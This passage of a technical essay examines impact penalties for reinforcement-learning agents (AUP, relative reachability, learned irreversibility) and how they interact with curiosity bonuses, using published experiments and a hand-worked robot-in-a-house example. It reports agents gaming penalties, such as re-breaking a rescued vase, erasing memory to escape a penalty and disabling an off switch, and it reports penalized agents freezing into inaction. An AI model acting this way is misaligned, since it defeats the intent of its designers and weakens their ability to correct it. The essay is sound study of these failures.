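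If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent never acted, the penalty gives the agent no reason to stop the customer from eating. But this baseline causes a different problem when the agent's task is to rescue a vase from the end of a belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase is a departure from the baseline, and the agent keeps incurring a penalty for it. Agents with a discounted relative reachability penalty took the vase off the belt, collected the reward and then put the vase back on to break. An agent without any penalty almost always left the vase safe.

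The *stepwise inaction* baseline solves this by comparing each action with doing nothing for that one step. Once the vase is off the belt, the agent incurs no penalty for leaving it there. But an action can have delayed effects. When the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole one step later, so the agent has to simulate several steps of inaction after its action and compare the result with doing nothing throughout. Turner and colleagues calculate how much a one-step comparison can miss. If an agent disables its off switch two steps before shutdown, the penalty measured on a goal of staying switched on is 1 instead of 1/(1 − γ), which is 250 at the discount of 0.996 that they used.

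The baseline also determines whether a curious robot has a reason to tidy up. Suppose it opens a cupboard to look inside. If the baseline is inaction since the start, the robot is penalized at every step until it closes the door, so it has a reason to close it. With the stepwise baseline and discounting, the penalty is 0.005 for opening the door and another 0.005 for closing it, because closing also departs from doing nothing, so leaving the cupboard open would result in a slightly smaller total penalty.

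Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, discuss a higher-stakes version in which an agent goes shopping and leaves the front door open, and the wind knocks over a vase. The stepwise baseline penalizes the agent for the vase when it opens the door, whether or not it then closes the door. They conclude that neither baseline distinguishes desirable from undesirable undoing.

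Doing nothing isn't always safe. A car on a winding road will crash if the agent driving it does nothing. An impact penalty that compares the agent's actions with that crash doesn't penalize it for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled the coffee anyway.

### Green cells in SafeLife

Those experiments used grids with at most one side effect to avoid. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tested AUP in SafeLife, a set of randomly generated puzzles with billions of possible states. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid survive, die or come to life depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. The agent sees a 25-by-25-cell area around itself. It can move, push crates, and create or destroy a living cell next to it.

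In this world, no cell is born or dies in the eight squares surrounding the agent, so the agent can disrupt a changing pattern just by moving closer to observe it.

In three of the four tasks, the agent earned points for building grey cells in marked areas, and in the fourth for removing red cells. Green cells had the same role as the vase, because they didn't affect the agent's reward. To score side effects, the researchers compared the final arrangement of green cells with the one that would have developed without the agent. A score of 0 means the agent disturbed nothing, and each disturbed pattern adds about 4.

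Random goals over billions of states would take far too long to learn, so the researchers derived a single auxiliary goal from the agent's observations. The agent acted at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress each image the agent saw into a single number. The auxiliary goal was to make that number high. The agent spent a million steps learning how well it could do this from different situations, then trained on the task with the AUP penalty while λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1.

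There were four agents for comparison. PPO used the same learning algorithm without a penalty, and DQN used an older algorithm without one. Another AUP agent had a goal based on a random mixture of pixels. The fourth, called Naive, paid for roughly every cell that differed from its starting value, which is plain distance with the starting state as the baseline. The table shows the main AUP agent's results relative to PPO:

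| Task | Side effects | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Building, easy version | 28% | Higher |
| Building among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Building while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |
| Removing red cells | About 75% | About the same |

The Naive agent disturbed fewer green cells than AUP in two of the tasks but earned less reward in every task. When new cells appeared at random, it moved erratically and usually earned no reward, probably because it was penalized for changes it hadn't made.

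AUP left its agent freer to act because it penalizes reversible changes only lightly. Turner and colleagues prove that, for goals with rewards between 0 and 1 per step, the values of two states differ by at most (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ) if the agent can get from either state to the other within k steps. At γ = 0.99, this limit is 1 for a change that takes one step to undo, about 9.6 for one that takes ten, and 100 for one that the agent can't undo. An agent could therefore move crates aside and put them back later with only a small penalty.

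The results depended heavily on the weight of the penalty. The researchers varied the final value of λ on the easy building task:

| Final λ | Side-effect score | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 4.25 | 31.4 |
| 0.1 | 2.19 | 30.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 12.1 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.0 |

With a penalty weight of 0.1, the agent halved its side effects with almost no loss in task performance. To bring them close to zero, it had to give up most of the task, and with the largest weight it stopped moving.

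With eight auxiliary goals instead of one, the reward fell to 0.2, which surprised the researchers because more goals had worked better in the small grids. The benefit also shrank when every episode brought a new puzzle. The best version then scored 3.95 on side effects, compared with 5.04 without a penalty, and earned the same reward.

None of these agents had a curiosity bonus, so the study doesn't show how AUP would restrain a curious agent. AUP also doesn't make exploration safe. During the first 1.1 million steps, while the agent was learning what to preserve, nothing discouraged it from destroying green cells. A robot that learned its penalty this way could break many vases before the penalty took effect.

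### Problems that later work found

Lindner and colleagues point out that many real environments are chaotic, so a small action can eventually change almost everything. The air a robot displaces may alter next month's weather. If an agent predicts such effects accurately, every action, even rolling up to a window, departs greatly from the baseline. A high penalty then stops the agent from acting, while a low one may allow real damage. A designer who gradually lowers the penalty weight λ may go directly from an agent that does nothing to one that is unsafe.

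The size of an impact is also a poor guide to its harm. In another of their examples, an AI system that runs a chemical plant is penalized for each kilogram of waste, so it may choose a reaction that produces a little poison over one that produces a lot of oxygen.

*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead penalizes harm relative to a reference action. For example, surgery may leave a patient with early-stage disease worse off than a milder treatment would. An agent that looks at something or opens a door incurs no penalty if the action is harmless. But the designer then has to estimate harm, which general impact penalties were meant to make unnecessary.

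*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), which studies how to train neural networks to care for others, observes that AUP preserves the agent's own options. If a tall robot moves its owner's glasses to the top of a wardrobe, the penalty is small because the robot can fetch them again in a few steps, even though the owner can't reach them. The paper first limits harm to others, then lets the agent pursue its own objective within that limit.

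Agents still respond to penalties by doing nothing. *RLVP* (2026), which studies penalties for breaking rules that a program can check, calls this failure the *inaction trap*. With a penalty and no reward for the outcome, task success fell to zero in every run. The paper recommends also giving credit for following the rules and starting training with a few demonstrations. Kovalenko and Redchych similarly found, in work on labelled tools, that training a small model to avoid known mistakes added nothing to training it on correct examples.

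### Is knowledge an impact?

So far, the penalty for looking has been at most the penalty for moving the camera. What the robot learned by looking has not affected the penalty, because the standard formulas assume that the agent knows the whole state. Such an agent learns nothing by looking, so looking can't make it better at an auxiliary goal.

A real robot knows only part of the state, and how well it can pursue a goal depends on what it believes. Suppose that the flowers in a garden form one of four patterns, which the robot considers equally likely. An auxiliary goal pays 1 for naming the right pattern, with one attempt allowed, and γ is 0.99. If the robot looks through the window now, it can then name the pattern, which is worth 1. If it does nothing now and looks at the next step, it gets the same reward one step later, worth 0.99. Before scaling, AUP charges the difference:

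|1 − 0.99| = 0.01

Now suppose that someone is about to close the shutters for good. If the robot does nothing, it will have to guess, and a guess is worth 0.25. The charge for looking is

|1 − 0.25| = 0.75

The robot gains 2 bits of information in both cases, but its penalty is 75 times as large in the second. AUP bases the penalty on how much better off the robot is than if it had waited, not on how much it learns, so observations that can't be delayed get the largest penalties.

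The scaling can make this penalty larger or smaller. If naming the pattern is the only goal, dividing by the value of doing nothing gives 0.75/0.25, or 3. If there are 29 other goals, each worth 1 and unrelated to the garden, the penalty falls to 0.75/29.25, or about 0.03.

The penalty again depends on the baseline. With the stepwise baseline, the robot incurs it once. If the baseline is inaction since the start, the robot is always compared with one that never looked, so it incurs a penalty of 0.75 at every step for as long as it remembers the pattern. It could end the penalty by erasing its memory, much as the agent at the conveyor belt put the vase back.

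Relative reachability doesn't penalize this knowledge, because the robot can reach the same states of the house and garden whether or not it has looked. Even if we applied the loss-only rule to the naming goal, the penalties would be max(0.99 − 1, 0) and max(0.25 − 1, 0), both zero, because being able to name the pattern is a gain.

Looking avoids a penalty only if the designer leaves the robot's memory out of the state. If memory is included, a robot that can't forget loses access to the state in which it didn't know the pattern and to the states in which it remembers one of the other three. Averaged over the five memory states, one for not knowing and one for each pattern, the loss is about 0.35, far more than for opening a door.

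It isn't obvious that an agent should be able to gain knowledge without a penalty. Turner and colleagues penalize gains because an agent that gains abilities may become harder to correct, and information can provide abilities. Suppose an auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for opening a safe with a four-digit code, again with one attempt. If the robot reads the code from a note that someone is about to burn, the value of the goal rises from 0.0001 to 1. Many owners would want a penalty for that. They wouldn't want one for checking whether there is smoke in the kitchen, but a goal of naming the source of the smoke would produce a similar penalty. The designer would have to decide which facts are sensitive and choose the goals accordingly.

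Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, extends AUP to agents that see only part of the state. The extension, belief-AUP, compares the agent's beliefs before and after it acts:

penalty = (1/k) · Σᵢ |E_b[uᵢ] − E_b′[uᵢ]|

Here b is the belief before the action and b′ the belief after it. Each of the k auxiliary scores uᵢ describes the state itself. For example, a score could be 1 if the agent's off switch works and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that the switch works, and a person's reply convinces it that the switch does. The expected score rises from 0.5 to 1, so the penalty on this score is 0.5, although nobody has touched the switch. If the agent had averaged over the possible replies before comparing expected scores, the expected score would have stayed at 0.5 and the penalty would have been zero.

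This matters a lot in Nayebi's design, which weights the impact penalty so heavily that no ordinary task reward can make up for it. If a designer added a curiosity bonus to the task reward and penalized changes in belief, the agent would have to avoid any informative observation that affected one of the scores. Nayebi's list of future work includes extending the method to agents that use tools for hours and to open-ended actions such as robot control.

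### Learning which changes go only one way

All of these penalties need a baseline, so the agent has to predict what would have happened otherwise. Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues (2019), in *Learning the Arrow of Time*, do without one. They train a neural network to give each state a number h that tends to rise as time passes. In recordings of an agent that moves at random, broken vases accumulate and never mend, so states with more broken vases get a higher h. The agent walks left about as often as it walks right, so its position hardly affects h. The reward is

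r_total = r − β · max(h(sₜ) − h(sₜ₋₁), 0)

The paper notes that r may include an exploration bonus, so the formula can reward an agent for novelty and penalize it for irreversible changes.

The network has to learn from recordings of clumsy behaviour. Rahaman and colleagues use the example of *kintsugi*, the Japanese art of repairing broken pottery. If the recordings showed a kintsugi master at work, the network would learn that broken vases become whole and might penalize the agent for mending them.

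They tested the method in a world of seven by seven squares, each with a 50% chance of containing a vase, which disappears if the agent steps on it. The network learned from 4,096 random walks of 128 steps. Its output, h, stayed level while the agent walked around and rose by a similar amount each time the agent broke a vase. The hundredth broken vase should therefore be penalized about as much as the first, whereas relative reachability penalized each further vase less in the room with three vases. In Sokoban, h rose sharply when the agent pushed a box against a wall, but not when it walked around.

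The researchers then trained an agent to reach a goal within 30 steps, with a penalty of 4 points for each vase it broke. It broke fewer vases than an agent without the penalty, but it also reached the goal less often. The paper shows both results only as curves. Some of the failures were unavoidable because in some layouts the agent could not reach the goal without breaking a vase. The agent earned points for getting closer to the goal and had no curiosity bonus, so the researchers did not test the penalty together with a curiosity bonus, which the formula allows.

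Rahaman and colleagues also suggest using h as a curiosity reward, by rewarding the agent when h falls. The agent would then seek out states that random behaviour seldom reaches. This rewards the agent for altering the world, but favours alterations that repair it. In a world of tomato plants that dry out over time, h fell whenever the agent watered a plant, by an amount that closely tracked the moisture the plant gained.

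The network can't distinguish damage from other things that only increase. When the researchers added random noise to the state, the jumps for broken vases remained clearly visible. When they added a clock, the network relied on it, and h rose at every step. Without a threshold, the penalty would then apply even when an agent stood still. A robot's memory would probably cause the same problem if it were part of the state, because a record of what the robot has seen also grows over time. The robot would then be penalized for each new thing it saw, as if it had broken something.

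## One house, four curiosity rewards and one penalty

Rahaman and colleagues allowed for a reward that is the sum of a curiosity bonus and an impact penalty, but didn't test it. We can calculate by hand what a robot with this reward would do in a small, invented house. Nobody has run this example as an experiment.

Besides standing still, the robot can do four things:

- Look through a window. The garden has one of four planting patterns, which the robot considers equally likely. Looking changes nothing.
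- Press a remote control. The television has five pictures, and each press replaces the current one with one of the other four at random.
- Knock over a vase. The robot knows exactly how the shards will lie, and it can't mend the vase.
- Break the seal on a box to see what is inside. The robot considers eight possible contents equally likely, and it can't reseal the box.

The objects have 5 × 2 × 2 = 20 configurations, given five pictures, a vase that is whole or broken, and a seal that is intact or broken. The garden's pattern and the box's contents aren't part of the configuration because the robot can't change them. The robot's position and memory aren't part of it either.

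Under the window-and-vase test, the robot's rewards from the window and the remote are for observation-seeking novelty. Any reward from the vase or the box is for world-altering novelty, even if the robot breaks the seal only to learn something.

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts the actions of language-model agents much as Kovalenko and Redchych sort software tools, but it divides correctable changes in two. An agent can exactly undo a *reversible* action, such as creating a file, but can only make up for a *compensable* one, for example by sending a correction after a mistaken email. On this scale, the remote is roughly reversible, and the vase and the seal are irreversible.

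Zhai and colleagues study users who change their minds while an agent is working. If the agent has only looked things up or made reversible changes, it can adapt to new instructions with almost no extra effort. After an irreversible action that conflicts with the new instructions, no planning method can fully satisfy the user, as when an owner decides too late that the box was a present.

### What the robot earns the first time

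These are the bonuses for doing each thing first, starting with everything intact:

| Bonus | Window | Remote | Vase | Seal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain, in bits | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Surprise, in bits | 2 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Count of full states, 1/√N | 0.71 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Count of observations, 1/√N | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Change, in objects altered | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Information gain here measures what the robot learns about the garden and the contents of the box. Pressing the remote reveals nothing about either, but the robot can't predict the next picture, so with a surprise bonus it earns 2 bits for every press. The window and the box can each surprise it only once.

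The zero for the remote assumes the robot knows the odds. If it started by treating every possible set of odds as equally likely and was rewarded for learning them, its first press from a given picture would provide about 0.44 bits, and later presses less. Practical estimates of information gain can be less accurate. The estimate Mantiuk and colleagues used, for example, didn't account for the fact that experience could never make slippery ice predictable, so a robot using a similar estimate might keep pressing the remote.

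The full-state count starts at one for the initial configuration. Looking through the window leaves the configuration unchanged, so its count rises to two and the bonus is 1/√2, or about 0.71. The robot would earn the same by standing still, so this bonus gives it no reason to look. If the designer counts observations instead, the view is new and earns 1, as do the shards, the open box and the new television picture.

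An observation-based measure can therefore fail to distinguish looking through the window from opening the box. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) measures how often an agent's information-gathering actions reveal a new observation, and it counts both "open" and "examine" among those actions. Counting "open" is reasonable for cupboards, but it would give a robot the same credit for breaking the box's seal as for looking at the garden.

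### Subtracting relative reachability

Now suppose that the designer subtracts relative reachability, the share of the 20 configurations that the robot can no longer reach:

r_total = r_intrinsic − λ · (share lost)

The robot incurs the penalty once, when it acts. Looking doesn't make any configuration unreachable, and neither does pressing the remote, because the robot can always get back to any picture eventually. Breaking the vase or the seal makes 10 of the 20 configurations unreachable, so the penalty for either is 0.5λ.

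With the change bonus, breaking the vase earns 1 − 0.5λ, so it stops being worthwhile above λ = 2. The same goes for the seal. The threshold is also 2 for a short-sighted robot that counts full states, although this robot may wait before breaking anything. At λ = 1, a break earns it 0.5. A television picture it has seen only a few times earns more than that, but the fifth sighting earns 0.45, so the robot then breaks the vase.

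The information-gain robot never has a reason to break the vase for its own sake, however small the penalty. The box is worth 3 − 0.5λ and the window 2. If the robot discounts later rewards, it opens the box first when λ is below 2 and looks through the window first when λ is above 2. It learns nothing more from the window after one look, so it then opens the box unless λ is above 6, three times the weight that stops the change-seeking robot.

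The surprise robot has the same thresholds for the box, but it can also earn reward from the remote. Above λ = 2, it earns more from pressing the remote than from opening the box, and that reward never runs out. It could spend its whole life in front of the television and never touch the seal. The change-seeking robot also earns a full point for every press, so at any λ above zero, it does better by pressing a working remote than by breaking things. Its threshold of 2 matters only when the batteries are flat.

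These thresholds also assume the robot considers one break at a time. After one break, only ten configurations remain, and breaking the other object loses five of them, for a penalty of 0.25λ. A change-seeking robot that plans both breaks earns 2 for a total penalty of 0.75λ, so it stops only when λ is above 2.67. The information-gain robot has no reason to break the vase first, since that would add to its total penalty. But if a cat has already broken the vase, the penalty for breaking the seal falls to 0.25λ, and the robot will open the box at any λ up to 12.

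Planning makes a much larger difference to the robot that counts full states. A broken vase gives it five new configurations to visit, one for each picture, and breaking the seal as well gives it another five. Over 60 evenly spread visits, its bonuses total about 28 if it breaks nothing and 42 if it breaks both objects. A far-sighted robot would therefore break things at any λ below about 18.

In the discounted version that Krakovna and colleagues also use, with γ = 0.99, a press of the remote incurs a penalty of about 0.008λ, because the robot will probably need several more presses to get the old picture back. The change-seeking robot would stop using the remote only above λ = 130, which is far higher than the value at which it stops breaking things.

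### Estimating what can be undone

The robot has to know which configurations it can still reach. Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025), in *Learning to Undo*, let an agent estimate this from its own experience. For each action a in a state s, the agent records how often it gets back to s within K steps. With Φ as the estimated chance of getting back, its reward is

r_total = r − λ · (1 − Φ(s, a))

If the robot keeps pressing the remote, each press after the first has a one in four chance of restoring the original picture. At K = 10, Φ is about 0.94 and the penalty is 0.06λ. At K = 3, the penalty is 0.42λ. For a broken vase or seal, Φ is zero and the penalty is the full λ. This is true even if the robot has already broken the other object, so the cat would make no difference.

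But this estimate doesn't distinguish changes the robot can't undo from changes it didn't undo. If the robot usually presses the remote once and then breaks the vase, it never returns to the earlier configuration, so the press also comes to look irreversible. If Φ starts at zero, the robot treats every untried action as irreversible, while if Φ starts at 1, it treats breaking a vase as harmless at first. Because each experience changes Φ only slightly, it may then break many vases before it learns otherwise.

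In a simple grid beside a cliff, the method of Sorstkins and colleagues reduced falls by more than 99.8% and raised the average return by 55%. But the method includes a *rollback*, which returns the agent to its previous state when an action turns out much worse than expected, and they found in tests that this was the most important component. Rollback is possible in a simulator, but it couldn't restore a vase that the agent had broken in a house. The results therefore provide little evidence of how well the penalty would work alone.

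### Penalizing every difference

Plain distance from inaction is simpler because it counts the objects that differ from how they would have been if the robot had done nothing. If we again apply the penalty once per action, it is 0 for the window and λ for each of the other three. This table gives the weight at which each action, considered alone, stops being worthwhile. "Never" means the action isn't worthwhile at any weight above zero, and "always" means it is worthwhile at every weight.

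| Bonus | Remote, reachability | Vase, reachability | Seal, reachability | Remote, distance | Vase, distance | Seal, distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain | Never | Never | 6 | Never | Never | 3 |
| Surprise | Always | Never | 6 | 2 | Never | 3 |
| Full-state count | Always | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Change | Always | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For the change-seeking robot, the bonus and the distance penalty both count altered objects, but with opposite signs, so they sum to (1 − λ) times the number of objects altered. If a designer gradually lowers the penalty weight λ, the robot has no reason to touch anything until λ falls below 1. Every alteration then becomes worthwhile at once, including those to the remote, the vase and the seal. This is exactly the jump from inaction to danger that Lindner and colleagues warned about.

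The surprise robot behaves even more awkwardly when λ is between 2 and 3. The distance penalty for pressing the remote then exceeds the reward, so the robot stops using this harmless source of surprise but still breaks the seal, which is destructive.

The result changes if the robot is penalized at every step for as long as an object differs from the inaction baseline. Suppose that λ is 0.5 and the change-seeking robot has 50 steps left. Breaking the vase now would bring a total penalty of 25 points. If the robot keeps pressing the remote, the television shows the original picture a fifth of the time, so the robot gets a reward of 1 per step and an average penalty of 0.4. It therefore presses the remote and leaves the vase intact, as it would with relative reachability. But if the remote stopped working, the robot could wait until its last step and then break the vase for a net gain of 0.5.

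### The thresholds depend on the units

A threshold of 2 or 6 isn't a safety setting that a designer could use in a real house. The numbers compare bits, counts and altered objects with a share of configurations, and no natural exchange rate exists between them. Other common formulas for the same kinds of curiosity give different thresholds for leaving the seal alone, with the same reachability penalty:

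| Bonus for opening the box | Size | Threshold for λ |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain, in bits | 3 | 6 |
| Information gain, with natural logarithms | 2.08 | 4.2 |
| Brier gain, after looking through the window | 0.875 | 1.75 |
| C-BET | 0.5 | 1 |

The Brier gain is another belief-based reward that Viteri and colleagues studied, and C-BET is Parisi and colleagues' bonus for rare changes. The first two rows contain the same information in different units.

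The penalty also depends on how the designer describes the objects. Suppose the designer distinguishes nine ways the shards of the vase can lie. If the robot can choose among them but can't rearrange the shards later, breaking the vase rules out nine of its ten possible conditions, for a penalty of 0.9λ. If the arrangement is random, the robot never had more than a one in nine chance of reaching any particular heap, so it loses less by breaking the vase and the penalty is only 0.19λ. The change-seeking robot's threshold is 1.1 in the first case and 5.3 in the second.

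A correctly chosen weight may not stay correct during training. Burda and colleagues found that the size of a prediction-error bonus varied greatly between environments and over time, so they divided it by a running estimate of how much the total bonus varied. If the raw bonuses halve as the robot learns, this division eventually returns them to their original size. A designer who chose λ for the undivided bonus would then have a penalty half as strong relative to the bonus as intended.

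A designer can also shrink a bonus by lowering its weight w over time. At λ = 3, opening the box has a penalty of 1.5 and a bonus of 3w, so the information-gain robot opens it only while w is above 0.5. If the robot hasn't found the box by the time w falls to 0.5, it will leave the seal intact.

Published thresholds are no easier to transfer. In Turner and colleagues' small grids, agents with AUP never reached the goal when λ was above 1. Reaching the goal earned 1 point, but it also ended the episode, so the agent could no longer pursue any auxiliary goal. After scaling, the penalty for this loss was exactly λ. The scaling makes the threshold the same for any set of auxiliary goals, but if reaching the goal earned 10 points, the threshold would be 10.

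Krakovna and colleagues tried eight penalty weights between 0.1 and 300 in each environment and kept the one with the best score on a performance measure that the agent couldn't see. This measure included the side effect they wanted to prevent. To tune the robot in the same way, an owner would have to know in advance that the vase and the seal mattered.

The zeros in the tables are more reliable than the thresholds, because rescaling a bonus leaves its zeros unchanged. The information-gain robot still gets no bonus for breaking the vase, and the change-seeking robot gets none for looking. Rescaling also preserves the order within each row, so the box still provides more information than the window.

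### Which combinations conflict

Under undiscounted relative reachability, a robot that seeks change can press the remote all day without a penalty. The penalty conflicts with the change bonus only over the vase and the seal, whereas a plain distance penalty conflicts with it over everything the robot could do to earn the bonus.

The information-gain robot gains nothing from the remote or the vase, so both penalties leave it free to look through the window. Both penalize it for breaking the seal on the box. Rewarding knowledge doesn't remove this conflict between reward and penalty, and even makes it harder to resolve, because in these units the robot gains more from breaking the seal than the change-seeking robot does.

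Whether the penalty should outweigh the curiosity reward depends on what is in the box. If it contains a present, the owner wants the seal intact. If it might contain leaking batteries, the owner probably wants the robot to look. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, so a designer could give no weight to configurations with an intact seal. Opening the box would then carry no penalty, but breaking the vase still would. However, the designer has to decide this for each object and needs to know what the object is for.

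Relative reachability can also fail to penalize a real loss. Suppose the robot can order an identical vase from a shop at the owner's expense. It can then reach all 20 configurations even after breaking the first vase, so the undiscounted penalty is zero. Zhai and colleagues would probably call this compensable rather than reversible, because someone has to pay for the replacement. The change-seeking robot would earn 1 point for breaking each vase and another for replacing it.
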